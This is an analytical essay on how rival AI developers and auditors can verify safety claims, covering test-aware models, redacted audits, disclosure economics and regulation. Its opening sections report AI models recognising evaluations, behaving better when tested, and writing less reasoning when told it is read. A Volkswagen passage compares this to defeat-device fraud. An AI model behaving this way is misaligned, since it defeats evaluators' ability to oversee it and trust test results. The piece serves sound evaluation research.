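A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Her account is second-hand, but it fits an open statement, quoted by NPR, in which OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that researchers were "losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

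Measuring what a model can do has become harder too. In June 2026, METR could not robustly measure the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, even with access to its reasoning.

Test results can change greatly if a model detects that it is being tested. For example, a model might give a harmful answer to 1% of a certain kind of request in ordinary use, but never when it detects a test.

| Share of trials the model recognises | Harmful answers in the test | Chance of none in 300 trials |
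|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Half | 0.5% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 74% |

The verifier could correct the result if it knew what share of the trials the model had recognised as tests. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, but if the model recognised a random half of them, the limit would be 0.2%. Recognition is probably not random, though. A model may be more likely to recognise a test when the request is about weapons than when it is about cooking, so the trials that matter most could be the ones it recognises.

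A figure for how often a model recognises a test, such as "half the time", can also mislead in either direction. It can overstate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. The figure can also be too low, because testers who look for recognition in a model's written reasoning will miss it when the model doesn't write it down. In METR's work on GPT-5, an AI review of the reasoning helped to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This method becomes less useful if newer models write down less when they expect their reasoning to be read.

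Confidential testing makes it harder to notice when a model suspects it is being tested. If an enclave releases only a pass and deletes the transcripts, it also deletes any remark by the model that it was probably in a test. The two companies could have the testing program count such remarks and report the number with the result. The program could also report whether the model behaved worse in trials without these remarks, as long as there are enough of those trials to avoid revealing individual answers.

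### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently when they were being tested, as evaluators fear AI models might. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software to detect official emissions tests. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

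The laboratories had measured correctly, so neither better auditors nor a repeat of the standard test, even at a fully independent laboratory, would have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detector deliberately, but a model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. A developer can therefore be honest about its tests and still be wrong about its model. A company's statement that nobody built a test detector would have been valuable evidence about a car, but it is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

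Testers could run the equivalent of a road test by checking how the model answers real customers, using an automated program so that no person reads the conversations. But dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in a million concerned biological weapons, the program would have to search about three billion to find 3,000. It could find them sooner by starting with conversations that the developer's filter flagged, but it would then miss whatever the filter missed. Testers could also take real conversations, with customers' consent, and change one request in each to a dangerous one, so that the test looks as much like ordinary use as possible.

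### A verdict without its reasons

A reader who has only a verdict can't find mistakes in the reasoning behind it. METR could challenge the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because Anthropic had published more than its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its employees as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. METR objected in its review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

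Even that report relied substantially on non-public evidence. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators tried to mark each place where such evidence had informed their own conclusions. These marks show a rival which parts of a verdict it can examine and which it has to take on trust.

METR's November study of Anthropic was heavily redacted, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent auditor might have read it differently, and outsiders can't judge which reading is better. In its May report on four companies, by contrast, METR stated that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. A rival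 should check for a statement like this before considering the report's verdict.

An auditor can say a lot about how strong its verdict is without revealing the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Brinsa attributes the "about twice as fast" estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that they were not unanimous.

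A rival could ask any auditor for the same kinds of information: a range, how much the auditor's team disagreed, and what finding would have changed the auditor's mind. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both the February and March versions and explained how its two reviews differed. Such a comparison shows readers what changed the reviewer's assessment.

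A second auditor can also study the sealed evidence and write down its conclusion before seeing the first auditor's. If the two disagree, the rival should give less weight to both conclusions.

### Properties without an agreed test

No agreed test, confidential or public, exists for some claims about AI, above all the claim that a model is aligned (that it reliably acts as its developers intend). Volkswagen's regulators, by contrast, agreed on what to measure. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Mallen said it is very difficult to make sure that test results show much about a model's behaviour in other settings.

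Full access doesn't remove this difficulty. METR saw Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and studied how much faster the company was improving its models, which sounds easier to judge than alignment. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while an index of benchmark scores was rising only 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster. It also warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, might exaggerate the real improvement.

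Secure hardware doesn't prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", but Rodriguez was unconvinced because Astra could often recognize the tests behind that description. Her objection would have been just as strong if OpenAI had run the same tests in a secure enclave.

Rivals can avoid part of the problem by checking a narrower claim. They might certify only that a model did not lie in any of 100 runs of each of 20 listed scenarios, without calling it "aligned." The verifier then has to judge how much it can infer from those results about the model in general, and two reasonable companies could disagree.

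### What a refusal to be checked shows

A developer may also decline to be checked. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why silence can imply bad news. Both considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they choose.

The same argument applies to developers. Suppose each developer privately knows its safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody disclosed anything, rivals would assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by proving its score. Rivals would then assume a score of 25 for those that hadn't disclosed, so every developer above 25 would disclose too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to disclose.

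The conclusion depends on disclosure being free. Suppose instead that it costs a developer as much as losing *c* points of reputation. Let *s* be the score below which developers stay silent. Rivals assume that a silent developer has the average score of that group, *s*/2. A developer exactly at *s* gains nothing either way, so

*s* − *c* = *s*/2, which means *s* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Score that rivals assume from silence |
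|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 5 | Scores below 10 | 5 |
| 20 | Scores below 40 | 20 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

At a cost of 20, silence is still a bad sign, but developers with scores of 2 and 39 both stay silent. At a cost of 50, silence reveals nothing about a developer's score.

AI developers can have a lot to lose from disclosure. McCandlish, for example, said Anthropic made its redactions to keep other developers from going faster. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing. A rival can't tell from outside whether this reason is sincere, but it is at least plausible. The company with the best methods has the most to lose by revealing them, so a developer that stays silent may as easily be the leader as a careless one.

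The argument also assumes that a developer has the evidence and that rivals know when it declines to show it. A developer that never ran a test has no result to hide, though the missing test is a reason to doubt its claim. Rivals can't conclude anything from a refusal they never hear about. This could have happened in METR's four-company exercise, which allowed a company to withdraw unannounced.

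A verifier can make a refusal more informative by making the check easier to accept. If it asks for full access to a rival's training methods, a refusal shows very little. If it offers to run a pass-or-fail test inside an enclave on a model the rival already sells, pay for the test, and submit its own model to the same one, the rival has few innocent reasons to refuse. The confidential methods described in earlier sections therefore also make refusals more informative.

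### Whether serious assurance requires disclosure

Some people argue that private checks between companies can't provide serious assurance, and that developers must disclose their evidence at least to a regulator. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed something close to this in a framework for governments. Developers would have to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, continually disclose results, risks and incidents, and answer to the government. The Decoder reports that the framework also includes a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, civil penalties for false statements, and power to block risky models.

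The strongest reason to involve a regulator is that developers can choose which evidence to show. If a rival asks for documents, a developer can leave the agreement instead of providing them. A regulator can demand the documents, protect employees who report omissions and punish lies. It can also compare companies, which METR avoided doing in its May report.

But a duty to disclose doesn't guarantee useful disclosure. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports with independent audits, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and has a separate policy that it follows in earnest. Companies may also want weaker laws than their published principles suggest. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic promoted to Congress in October would have overridden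 state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead said soon afterwards that the company would update that part.

The opposing view is that rivals can cooperate with much less evidence. In a 2024 essay, Brundage points out that inspectors routinely check that chemical factories aren't making weapons, while protecting the owners' intellectual property. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without sharing all the evidence, and that companies could exchange information step by step as trust grows. How much evidence is needed depends on how much uncertainty the observer will tolerate. Amodei's reason is speed. He wants legislation, but says "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), so he thinks companies should set standards together in the meantime, with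 embedded evaluators to verify them.

Brundage thinks some purposes need more than partial checks. His standard is that outsiders should be highly confident that a developer's statements about its risks are both complete and accurate, and he wrote that no pre-release testing had come close to meeting it. He also favours legally requiring companies to share information, so that none takes a commercial risk by disclosing alone.

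Much of this disagreement arises because people have different decisions in mind. Suppose a company that relies on a claim gains *G* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false. Relying on the claim is worthwhile when the company thinks the probability that it is true is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). The last column below assumes that the company initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and that the check passes 95% of true claims.

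| Loss compared with gain | Belief needed | False claims the check may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | About 47% |
| 9 times | 90% | About 11% |
| 99 times | 99% | About 1% |

The top row is the payoff example. A company deciding whether to match a rival's six-week delay might be in a similar position, since if it was wrong it would lose some weeks of its lead, and it could resume training as soon as it had doubts. An imperfect check by a competent auditor may be good enough for that decision. The bottom row fits better if the claim is that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, because many people could die if the claim was false and others relied on it. Nobody has shown that any existing audit passes only one false claim in a hundred.

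For claims of that kind, the advocates of disclosure have the better argument, because a dishonest developer has too many ways to pass a voluntary check. But a regulator would still have to judge models that can tell when they are being tested, and it has no better test for alignment than anyone else. A rival developer would see only the regulator's verdict, not the evidence behind it. The regulator would have more power than an auditor to demand the truth, but it might be less skilled at recognising it.
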